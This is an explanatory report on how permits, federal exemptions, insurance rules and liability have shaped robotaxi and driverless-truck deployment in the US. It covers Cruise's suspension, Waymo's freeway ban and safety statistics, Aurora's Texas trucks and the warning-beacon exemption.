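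Pushback from lawmakers and unions, reported by Streetsblog, explains Hochul's withdrawal of New York's robotaxi plan better than Uber's lobbying does. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) found that Uber and a group it backs spent $13.8 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of 2026, against Waymo's $1.1 million. These totals are weak evidence that Uber caused the withdrawal, because the Uber-backed group was campaigning to change car insurance and injury claims, and because the totals also cover the months after Hochul dropped the plan in February.

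### Cars without a steering wheel

State permission isn't enough for a vehicle that doesn't meet federal safety standards. Waymo mostly avoids this problem by using cars with ordinary controls, but Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal office inspects a new model before it goes on the road. Zoox certified that its vehicle met federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigated whether it did. In August 2025 the agency closed the inquiry and gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads. Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas the next month. To charge for rides, it needed a broader exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

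Tesla's two-seat Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals, and it has drawn a federal investigation too. A company that hopes to build hundreds of thousands of such cars would need 40 years to put the first 100,000 on the road under the exemption limit of 2,500 a year. The Trump administration is rewriting the standards for vehicles without manual controls, which could make most of these exemptions unnecessary.

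This is the clearest case of federal law holding back a vehicle design for reasons unrelated to how well it drives. But the law affects which vehicles companies use, and the company with the largest fleet avoided the restriction by keeping the steering wheel.

### Blocked fire trucks in San Francisco

Permit offices have often acted after something went wrong, which is the best argument against blaming them. San Francisco had the worst early problems. On August 10, 2023, the utilities commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise sell driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. The fire chief had asked it not to. Her department had logged 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in the way of its crews, for example by stopping in front of a fire station or driving into an emergency scene.

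A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on its way to a call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

Injury law handles delays to emergency vehicles badly. If a stalled robotaxi holds up an ambulance for two minutes and the patient dies, the family would have to prove that the delay caused the death, which is often impossible to know. A permit office can order the company to get its cars out of the way without that proof.

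California's April rules require a company to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area off-limits during an emergency, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of getting the message. Such rules were still needed after Cruise. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, and the company paused its service.

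### What happened to Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over while she was trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles an hour, before stopping again.

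That night, Cruise told reporters about the human driver and its own car's braking. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not point out the dragging. The DMV said it saw only the part that ended with the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators.

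Cruise's written reports were worse, because a bad connection can't explain them. Its first crash report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test there with a driver at the wheel. Two days later, Cruise stopped running driverless cars in every other state, although California had no power to require this. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

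The known penalties and payments vary a lot in size:

| Consequence for Cruise | Amount or effect |
|---|---|
| Utilities commission penalty | $112,500 |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 |
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1.5 million |
| Settlement with the injured woman | Reportedly $8 million to $12 million |
| Suspension of driverless permits | No driverless service in California from October 2023 |

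The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, and Cruise's settlement of the injury claim was roughly four to six times that. But GM lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, before restructuring costs, or more than $7 million a day. The fines and the highest reported settlement figure together equal less than two days of those losses.

The suspension hurt Cruise much more because it had almost nothing else to sell. GM was covering Cruise's losses in the hope that it would become a large driverless business, which it could not do in its home market without permits. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into the company.

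The DMV's suspension only partly explains the end of Cruise. GM kept funding the company for more than a year afterward, and when it quit, it cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. Waymo faced the same agencies in the same city and was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week by then. The suspension probably hurt Cruise by delaying it for a year while its main competitor grew quickly.

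Cruise's concealment also seems to have made the sanction heavier. After the collision with the fire truck, the DMV had asked only for a smaller fleet. The October crash was much more serious, but a human driver had started it, and Cruise might have got its permits back sooner if it had described the dragging at once. The sanction gave other companies a reason to tell the DMV everything. A fine of $1.5 million would not have persuaded a company that was losing nearly five times as much every day. A damages claim probably would not have either, since the woman's injuries were the same whatever Cruise told the regulators.

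### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV's latest order against Waymo is narrower. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless rides and testing on every freeway in the state, calling these operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

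This was a recurring fault. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier and stopped them in May after its cars entered work zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled the software and resumed the rides in late July. A little over three months later, the cars were driving into work zones again. The failed repair suggests that safety problems, and not only politics, keep robotaxis off certain roads.

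Waymo said the incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so nobody had a claim to bring, but the DMV could act on the near misses.

The order left Waymo's service on ordinary streets running and will stay in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order has no effect. The company said it wanted to review how its cars were performing there, which makes sense if the fault is in software the whole fleet shares.

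## Why did driverless trucks start in Texas and not California?

Trucks are a second test of whether law or technology decides where driverless vehicles run, because the same companies faced opposite rules in Texas and California. Texas has let automated trucks drive with nobody inside since 2017. Until April 28, 2026, California banned automated vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more from public roads, even for tests with a driver at the wheel. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that no other state had such a ban.

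California's ban is enough to explain why driverless trucks didn't start there, but it doesn't explain why regular driverless freight took almost eight years to begin on Texas highways.

### Why Texas allowed the trucks first

The 2017 Texas statute set no weight limit and at first required no permit, so a company with a working truck could start operating. California wrote its rules for cars and excluded heavy vehicles. DiFeliciantonio attributes this ban partly to unions' long-running objections about jobs. Those objections probably had more influence in California, where about one in seven workers belonged to a union in 2024, than in Texas, where about one in twenty did.

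California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was a bigger obstacle than its governor, Gavin Newsom. In 2023 Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks, calling the bill unnecessary, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV already had its own ban, which it kept for more than two years after the veto.

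The interstate between Dallas and Houston is busy with freight, fairly straight and rarely icy, so a company might well have started in Texas even if California had allowed driverless trucks.

### Aurora's launch and the observer

Aurora, which develops automated driving systems for trucks, began driverless service between Dallas and Houston on May 1, 2025. Its partners were Uber Freight and the carrier Hirschbach, Trucking Dive reported. On some trips an Aurora employee rode in the back of the cab as an observer.

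Fifteen days later Aurora moved the observer to the driver's seat. Its chief executive wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the truck maker Paccar had asked for a person there "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". The observer would not drive, and the automated system would still pull the truck over if something went wrong. Urmson said that Aurora's testing showed the truck didn't need anyone in the seat, but that the company had respected Paccar's request.

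Neither company gave any other reason. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reported that Urmson did not elaborate and that Paccar declined to comment. Paccar may have worried about being sued if a prototype part failed, or it may have had an engineering concern about the part. No regulator had asked for the change.

By then the trucks had driven just over 6,000 miles without a driver, or roughly 25 one-way trips. The launch showed that Texas law let a driverless truck carry freight, but also that a company with the state's permission and confidence in its own software can still depend on the truck's manufacturer.

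In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, apparently based on International's LT model rather than Paccar's Peterbilt. Roush, which fits the system, aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora calls these trucks driverless, but it also called the Peterbilts driverless while an observer sat at the wheel, so the word alone doesn't establish that the cabs are empty.

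### The warning-triangle rule

When a truck breaks down on a highway, federal rules require its driver to switch on the hazard flashers and set out warning devices within ten minutes. These are usually three reflective triangles placed at set distances in front of and behind the truck, and a truck with nobody aboard can't put them in place.

A company could legally run driverless trucks under the rule if it sent someone else to put out the triangles. But a crew driving at 60 miles an hour could only get there in time if the truck was within ten miles in either direction. The company would need about 12 crews on standby to cover 240 miles of highway. That would be very expensive for a handful of trucks, and each new route would need its own crews. An observer in the cab could presumably put out the triangles, so the rule mattered less to Aurora while it kept one there.

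Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked for permission to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, published their request in March 2023 and refused it in December 2024. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) gives detailed reasons for the refusal, some of them good.

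Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas interstate and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Overall, slightly more of them responded to warning beacons than to warning triangles, but the beacons did worse in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes. In a test-track study that Waymo sponsored, 9 of 12 drivers detected a truck with beacons parked after a curve in daytime, while all 12 detected the one with triangles. Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so the drivers might have been reacting to the truck itself.

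FMCSA also objected to the breadth of the request. The companies wanted an exemption covering every operator of driverless trucks in the country and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency invited them to reapply with better-defined beacons for particular companies and places.

Aurora sued. CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* reports that FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver in October 2025 and that Aurora said it would drop the case. The agency kept renewing the waiver, and Kodiak, another truck developer, also used it.

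When Aurora applied for a five-year exemption, it reported that 34 of its trucks had driven over 500,000 miles in the first three months and had no collisions while stopped with the beacons on. This is limited evidence of safety because the beacons were on for a total of nearly ten hours, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026).

FMCSA granted the exemption starting October 7, 2026. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) lists the conditions. The beacons need a backup power source and must come on within five minutes, and the trucks may not carry hazardous materials. Operators must report certain crashes within five days. Other companies can use the exemption if they notify the agency and show that they meet the conditions. An association of independent truckers objected that the tests covered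 too few weather, lighting and road conditions.

The agency had thus granted much of what it refused in 2024. It now had a more precise design and a year of use under the waiver to consider, but Aurora relied on the same two studies from 2022. The Trump administration took office between the refusal and the waiver, and its eagerness to remove obstacles to automated vehicles probably helped too.

### What replaced California's ban

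Truck developers in California must now complete the same two testing stages as robotaxi companies, but drive ten times as far. The California DMV requires 500,000 miles at each stage. Of the million miles in total, 200,000 must be driven in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A company can therefore do most of its test driving in Texas.

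Aurora's 34 trucks covered half a million miles in three months, so a fleet of that size could complete both stages in about six months. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first truck test permits in August 2026. Even at Aurora's earlier pace, neither could finish the required miles before early 2027. The DMV must also accept each company's safety case, and how long that takes is harder to predict.

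On August 5, days before the permits were issued, the California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, asked a state court to strike down the rules, which could end the program. The union argues that the DMV avoided a full economic study by using a procedure for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year (Teamsters, 2026). The DMV had estimated that heavy automated vehicles would eliminate no jobs. The union also says the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists.

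The union says the rules could eventually eliminate about 400,000 jobs, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). That number does little to support the legal argument about the first year, when companies would still be testing with drivers in the cab. The union has a better argument in its claim, reported by Missoula Current, that companies will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on buildings, trucks and staff in California. If they spend $200 million altogether, they only have to spend a quarter of it in the first year to reach the $50 million threshold.

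A win on this point would show that the DMV did its paperwork badly, not that the trucks are unsafe. But companies would be unable to get permission to run driverless trucks in California while the department did the study. The rules are also at political risk, because California gets a new governor in January 2027 and Xavier Becerra promised during the campaign to reverse them.

### Heavier trucks and larger claims

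A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, 16 times as much as a 5,000-pound robotaxi. At 65 miles an hour, it has more than 100 times the kinetic energy of the robotaxi at 25. Truck crashes are therefore more likely to kill or disable people, and the claims are more often large enough to pay for the engineers and lawyers needed in a lawsuit over the vehicle's design.

Juries have awarded enormous sums. In 2018 a Houston jury awarded about $90 million against the carrier Werner after a pickup slid across an icy interstate into the path of one of the company's trucks. The crash killed a seven-year-old boy and paralyzed his sister. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the judgment in June 2025, holding that the truck driver's speed had not legally caused the crash.

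Aurora had started driving to Houston eight weeks earlier, while the Werner judgment still stood, so fear of Texas juries evidently didn't stop it. In 2021, Texas had made trials less threatening for trucking companies by letting them keep much of the evidence about their general conduct out of the first phase. But it is hard to argue that Aurora chose Texas to escape large verdicts.

Equipment makers can face such awards too. In 2024 a St. Louis jury awarded $462 million against the trailer maker Wabash over the deaths of two men whose car went under the back of a trailer. A judge later cut the award to about $120 million. Paccar therefore had reason to be careful about prototype parts, though that may not have been its motive.

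Compulsory insurance covers very little of a claim this size. Federal rules require carriers hauling ordinary freight for hire between states to show $750,000 of coverage. That minimum has not changed since 1985, though prices have roughly tripled, and it would have covered less than 1 percent of the Werner award. Carriers of some hazardous cargo need $5 million. Many companies buy more than the minimum, but a small carrier with only $750,000 of coverage and a few mortgaged trucks is close to judgment-proof.

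Automation may help victims here by adding a defendant with more money. But the federal insurance minimum applies to the carrier, so a developer that only supplies software doesn't have to meet it. At launch, Aurora owned both the software and its Peterbilt trucks. When a carrier buys the truck and pays Aurora to drive it, the developer, the truck maker and the carrier share responsibility.

Suppose such a truck fails to stop for a traffic jam and causes $10 million of harm. The software may have detected the traffic late, but the carrier may also have neglected the brakes. The three companies can agree in advance, by contract, who reimburses whom. A carrier would be wise to insist that the developer pay for driving errors, because the carrier can inspect the brakes but not the software. The people in the stopped cars can sue all three companies regardless of those contracts.

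### The federal truck bill

The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill, would settle part of this. Its truck provisions would be the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22, 2026.

The bill would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck a human driver's duties. As Sidley reads it, the bill would therefore normally treat the manufacturer as the driver for liability purposes, much as Widen and Koopman proposed. It would not change existing strict liability or common-law defenses.

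It would also permit cab-mounted beacons by statute, so the industry would no longer depend on an exemption. The main safety requirement, according to Peters and colleagues, would be a documented safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Manufacturers would certify this themselves. Trucks carrying placarded hazardous materials would still need a human aboard.

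California could probably keep its permit system, at least at first. The bill extends FMCSA's existing power to set aside a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one, for example because the rule unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. FMCSA would have to hold a proceeding and make such a finding about California's requirement of a million test miles. It has seldom used the power, though in 2018 it displaced California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers.

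The bill had not become law by mid-November. After the Democrats won the House, advocates of transit and road safety petitioned them to abandon it. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, said Democrats would not start from scratch. The near-unanimous committee vote suggests that the truck provisions have a better chance than the SELF DRIVE Act for cars.

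### What stopped the trucks, and when

| Period | Main obstacle in Texas | Main obstacle in California |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to April 2025 | Technology | Technology, with a ban that also prevented testing |
| First half of May 2025 | None for a small service; the triangle rule made growth expensive | State ban |
| From May 16, 2025 | Paccar's request, for Aurora's Peterbilts | State ban until April 2026 |
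| Second half of 2026 | Supply of new trucks for Aurora, an unfinished safety case for Kodiak | Test miles and DMV approval |

Technology is in the first row because Texas had already permitted driverless trucks, but for years nobody used them for regular highway freight. Money and caution may also explain some of the delay. In a more recent example, Kodiak was already running driverless trucks on private oilfield roads in West Texas, but its safety case for long-haul highway driving was only 93 percent complete in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

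California's ban can't have delayed driverless freight by much before May 2025, since until then no company was running a driverless freight service on highways anywhere in the country. From then on, the ban kept out a truck that at least one company considered ready. Even before May 2025, though, it prevented developers from learning California's roads with a safety driver aboard, and they began doing so only in August 2026.

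## What do insurers require, and has liability made driverless cars safer?

Truck carriers that cross state lines must meet one federal insurance minimum. For robotaxi operators, the rules vary by state, from a $5 million requirement in California to no special rule in Colorado. Insurance and the threat of damages are supposed to compensate victims and make companies careful. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but there is little evidence that liability is the main reason.

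### What the states require

The figures below for California, Arkansas and Colorado come from *Highly automated vehicles*, a table of state laws by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Alabama's come from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) and Florida's from Dentons' *US Autonomous Vehicles Whitepaper* (2019). Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains the Texas rule.

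| State | Minimum liability coverage for a driverless commercial vehicle |
|---|---|
| California | $5 million |
| Arkansas | $750,000 to $5 million, depending on the vehicle and its use |
| Florida | $1 million (2019 law) |
| Alabama | $1 million per accident |
| Texas | Whatever the law already requires for that type and use of vehicle |
| Colorado | No separate rule |

Texas requires at least $30,000 of liability coverage per injured person for an ordinary private car, though vehicles that carry paying passengers may need more. If a robotaxi had only that much coverage, the cyclist with the $80,000 injury would have to collect the other $50,000 from the company. Waymo could easily pay her, but a startup running out of money might not be able to.

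Texas and California both accept self-insurance. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a company can show an insurance policy, proof of self-insurance, or a surety bond, which is a financial firm's promise to pay a judgment if the company doesn't. As of 2024, a company needed audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million for the previous three years to self-insure, according to California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance*. The statute behind the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 38750*, requires a manufacturer to have $5 million in coverage before it starts testing, regardless of fleet size. That would pay for about 62 injuries like the cyclist's, but Cruise reportedly paid more than $5 million to the woman its robotaxi dragged.

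Shavell's case for compulsory coverage depends on insurers pressing companies to take care, and a company that insures itself has no such outside check. This hardly matters for a company as rich as Waymo's parent, which bears the cost of every claim anyway. But a startup worth $5 million could pay less than half of a $12 million claim, and it would have no insurer pressing it to take more care.

An insurer can also ask for things that a state cannot. For example, it can refuse to quote a price until a company submits its crash history. When Texas wrote its 2026 rules, the city of Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash history, but the Texas DMV replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that the law did not allow it to require that.

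Insurance didn't cause any of the prominent robotaxi stoppages, including Uber's pause after the death in Tempe, Cruise's suspension and Waymo's freeway ban. If insurance rules keep companies out, they probably do so before launch. A small company that can't find an affordable policy would never apply for a permit, so nobody outside the company would hear about it.

### Nine claims instead of 78

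Insurance claims are also a useful measure of how safely the cars drive. Someone who brings a liability claim is saying that the insured car was at fault, so counting claims leaves out many crashes that other people caused.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied the claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared these with a baseline for human drivers, which Swiss Re built from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine property-damage claims, where human drivers would have produced 78, and two bodily-injury claims, where human drivers would have produced 26.

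Waymo's cars are new, while the average American car is more than a decade old and may lack automatic braking. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, the paper that reports the study, therefore made a second comparison with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Those percentages imply the figures in the middle column:

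| Claims over 25.3 million miles | All human drivers | Drivers of 2018–2021 cars | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | about 64 | 9 |
| Bodily injury | 26 | about 20 | 2 |

Newer cars thus account for only a small part of the difference. Luck is also unlikely to explain it, although Waymo had only two claims. If only chance affected the count, two claims would be consistent with a long-run average of up to about seven per 25.3 million miles, which is still more than 70 percent below the human figure.

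The study has other limits. Waymo helped write it and supplied the data on its own cars. Both injury claims were still open, so nobody knew what they would cost, and counting claims does not distinguish a bruise from a spinal injury. Insured drivers also drove on freeways and took long trips, which Waymo's cars seldom did in those years. The data include only the claims people file. If people with minor injuries do not file because a case against a software developer looks hopeless, the cars will look safer than they are.

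### Crashes, whoever was at fault

Waymo's own crash statistics avoid that last problem because they include every crash in which one of its moving cars hit something or was hit, regardless of blame. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had, 82 percent fewer with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers would have had 58. Nine crashes injured a cyclist, compared with an expected 65.

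Six months earlier the company had reported 92, 82 and 83 percent on the same three measures over 170.7 million miles. The results have held up while the fleet drove another 100 million miles.

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32 percent that people never report to the police. That adjustment raises the human rate by almost half, but without it Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

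The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most serious recent trouble. It doesn't adjust for time of day, though human drivers crash more late at night. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, so if a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the collision would not count.

An outside check supports the main result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. It had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

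The institute's results vary by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own page reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting raises the human benchmark in dense neighborhoods. The exact percentage depends on choices about the benchmark, though every reasonable choice so far has favored Waymo overall.

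### Too few miles to count deaths

Deaths are rare enough that even this much driving can't settle whether the cars are less deadly. With roughly one death per 80 million miles on American roads, the number to expect from human drivers is the distance divided by 80 million:

| Distance | Deaths expected at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 25.3 million miles (Swiss Re study) | 0.3 |
| 170.7 million miles (through 2025) | 2.1 |
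| 271.3 million miles (through June 2026) | 3.4 |

A fleet with the same death rate as the average driver would have two or fewer deaths over 271.3 million miles about a third of the time by chance. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a reliable comparison, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

The national rate is also a rough comparison. It includes rural highways, where people drive faster and crashes are more often fatal than on city streets. But many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles, so a fleet would be involved in more of them than this division suggests.

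A billion miles of driving would provide much stronger evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have 12 or 13 deaths over that distance, and a fleet half as deadly would have about six. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have six or fewer only about 3 percent of the time. Waymo drove 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it would reach a billion in early 2030 at that pace, and sooner if it keeps growing.

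### Could damages explain the safety record?

Ordinary injury claims cost too little to explain why companies made driverless cars safer. At human drivers' claim rate, Waymo would have faced 26 injury claims over 25.3 million miles, but it faced two. If each claim costs $80,000, like the cyclist's, the 24 it avoided would have cost $1.9 million, or less than 8 cents a mile. GM was losing more than $7 million a day on Cruise in 2023. No company would spend that much on a better driver to save $1.9 million in claims.

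But the $243 million award in a single case, Benavides, is more than 100 times that saving. If liability has made Waymo more careful, it is probably because its managers fear a verdict that large. Such a verdict would also bring terrible publicity and probably a suspended permit, so it is hard to say which of the three they fear most.

Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of liability either. Waymo, Cruise and Tesla all operated under much the same American injury law, yet their records and candor differ widely. Comparing states works badly too, because Waymo runs largely the same software everywhere, so its cars don't drive less carefully in states that are harder on plaintiffs.

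### School buses and recalls

Damages can do little about dangerous driving before anyone gets hurt, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. Changing Lanes reports that the Austin school district documented at least 25 occasions in the 2025–26 school year when a Waymo passed a stopped bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. As with the work-zone near misses, there is no injury claim to bring if the car doesn't hit anyone.

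Under federal law, a manufacturer that knows of a safety defect has to issue a recall and fix it, even if no one has been hurt. For driving software, the fix is usually an update sent to the whole fleet. Waymo recalled its software over the buses in December 2025, but the violations continued through January and another followed in March. In both this recall and the work-zone recall later in 2026, the company had to attempt a repair, but its first attempt didn't work.

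During those months Texas had no permit to suspend. Police can now send a traffic citation to the company that holds the state's new authorization. The Texas DMV says it is unlikely to act against an authorization unless the driving could cause serious injury or death. Repeatedly passing school buses would seem to meet that standard. California's regulator has already acted on near misses. The power to stop a robotaxi company's cars is the legal pressure most likely to change its behavior quickly.

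### Tesla's redacted reports

Regulators need to know about bad driving before they can respond to it. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, but it does not require them to report their mileage. The order is the only national source of this crash information. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

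Tesla's reports contain even less. By mid-March 2026, it had filed 15 for its Austin robotaxis, and in all of them it redacted the description of what happened as confidential business information. According to Changing Lanes, no other major operator does this. Elon Musk has said that the service's driving without a supervisor had led to no accidents or injuries, but outsiders can't use the reports to check that.

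Without the missing descriptions, outsiders can't sort Tesla's 15 crashes by severity, so they can't tell how bad its record is. Changing Lanes counted all 15 when it calculated a crash rate four times Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. But IIHS found that only 22 percent of the reported crashes it examined were serious enough for a person to have told the police. If that share held for Tesla, only about three of its crashes would count, or one per 240,000 miles, which is roughly the same as the benchmark. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because NHTSA has since stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents.

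Liability may be part of the reason for the secrecy, since a public description of a crash is useful to the lawyer of anyone who was hurt. Medical devices provide some evidence that publicity leads to lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected some reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database that it did not disclose. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that whether such reports were public substantially affected how likely a product was to attract litigation.

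Waymo, by contrast, apparently publishes its safety data because good numbers help it win over passengers, city councils and regulators. No law required it to do so. Concern for reputation therefore mainly pushes companies with good results to publish them. California no longer relies on voluntary disclosure, and its DMV now requires companies to report their mileage as well as their crashes.

### What happened when states limited lawsuits against drivers

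There is better evidence on how liability affects human drivers, because states changed their laws at different times and each state's drivers were subject to its rules. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. In that period, 16 states adopted no-fault insurance, under which people claim on their own policy after a crash and can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough.

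Most of those states made insurance compulsory at the same time, which had made it hard for earlier researchers to separate the two effects. Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. They controlled for permanent differences between states, nationwide trends, and factors such as income and unemployment. Limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the country.

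This is the best evidence that liability makes driving safer, but it isn't conclusive. The effect is surprisingly large, given that drivers already have a reason to be careful because they could be hurt themselves. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each change in the law, which left them with far less data, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Earlier studies had disagreed. Some found more deaths under no-fault, others found no clear effect, and one found fewer deaths.

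Cohen and Dehejia's result on insurance is weaker. Economists expect people to take less care once someone else will pay for their mistakes, which they call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13 percent. They used the new insurance laws to separate the effect of getting insured from other reasons a state's roads might be dangerous, and estimated that each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by 2 percent.

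Together, those two numbers imply that compulsory insurance should have raised deaths by about 5 percent. But when Cohen and Dehejia compared deaths directly before and after the laws, they found no significant change. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. They may be right, but the moral-hazard estimate still deserves less confidence than the no-fault estimate. A later article, *On the Road Again*, is consistent with the moral-hazard estimate. It found more traffic deaths in states that raised their insurance minimums between 1982 and 2006.

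Neither finding applies neatly to robotaxis. An insurer can't watch a motorist drive, but it can see every mile a fleet drives and every claim against it, and raise the premium within a year. The no-fault result doesn't count against Abraham and Rabin's compensation scheme, though it would also replace lawsuits. American no-fault laws relieved careless drivers of much of the cost of injuries, while Abraham and Rabin would make the manufacturer pay for every injury its cars cause. The 6 percent figure is better read as a warning against federal or state laws that would block injury claims without replacing them.

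### What lawsuits did to medical implants

Liability could also discourage companies from building safer products at all. The clearest example comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had much more money. Makers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. Large suppliers concluded that their small sales to implant companies weren't worth the risk, and many stopped selling to them.

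*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate problems. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants probably doesn't explain the drop. DuPont's patenting in polymers didn't suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

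In 1998 Congress exempted from liability suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but their estimate doesn't subtract any benefit from fewer failures.

The same problem could arise with driverless cars when a large supplier earns little from a risky customer. A carmaker that sells 500 vehicles to a robotaxi startup might not want to be the only solvent defendant after a crash. Paccar's request for an observer in Aurora's trucks may have been a mild case of this, though Paccar never said so. Waymo is better protected because it can pay its own claims, which gives an injured person less reason to sue its suppliers.

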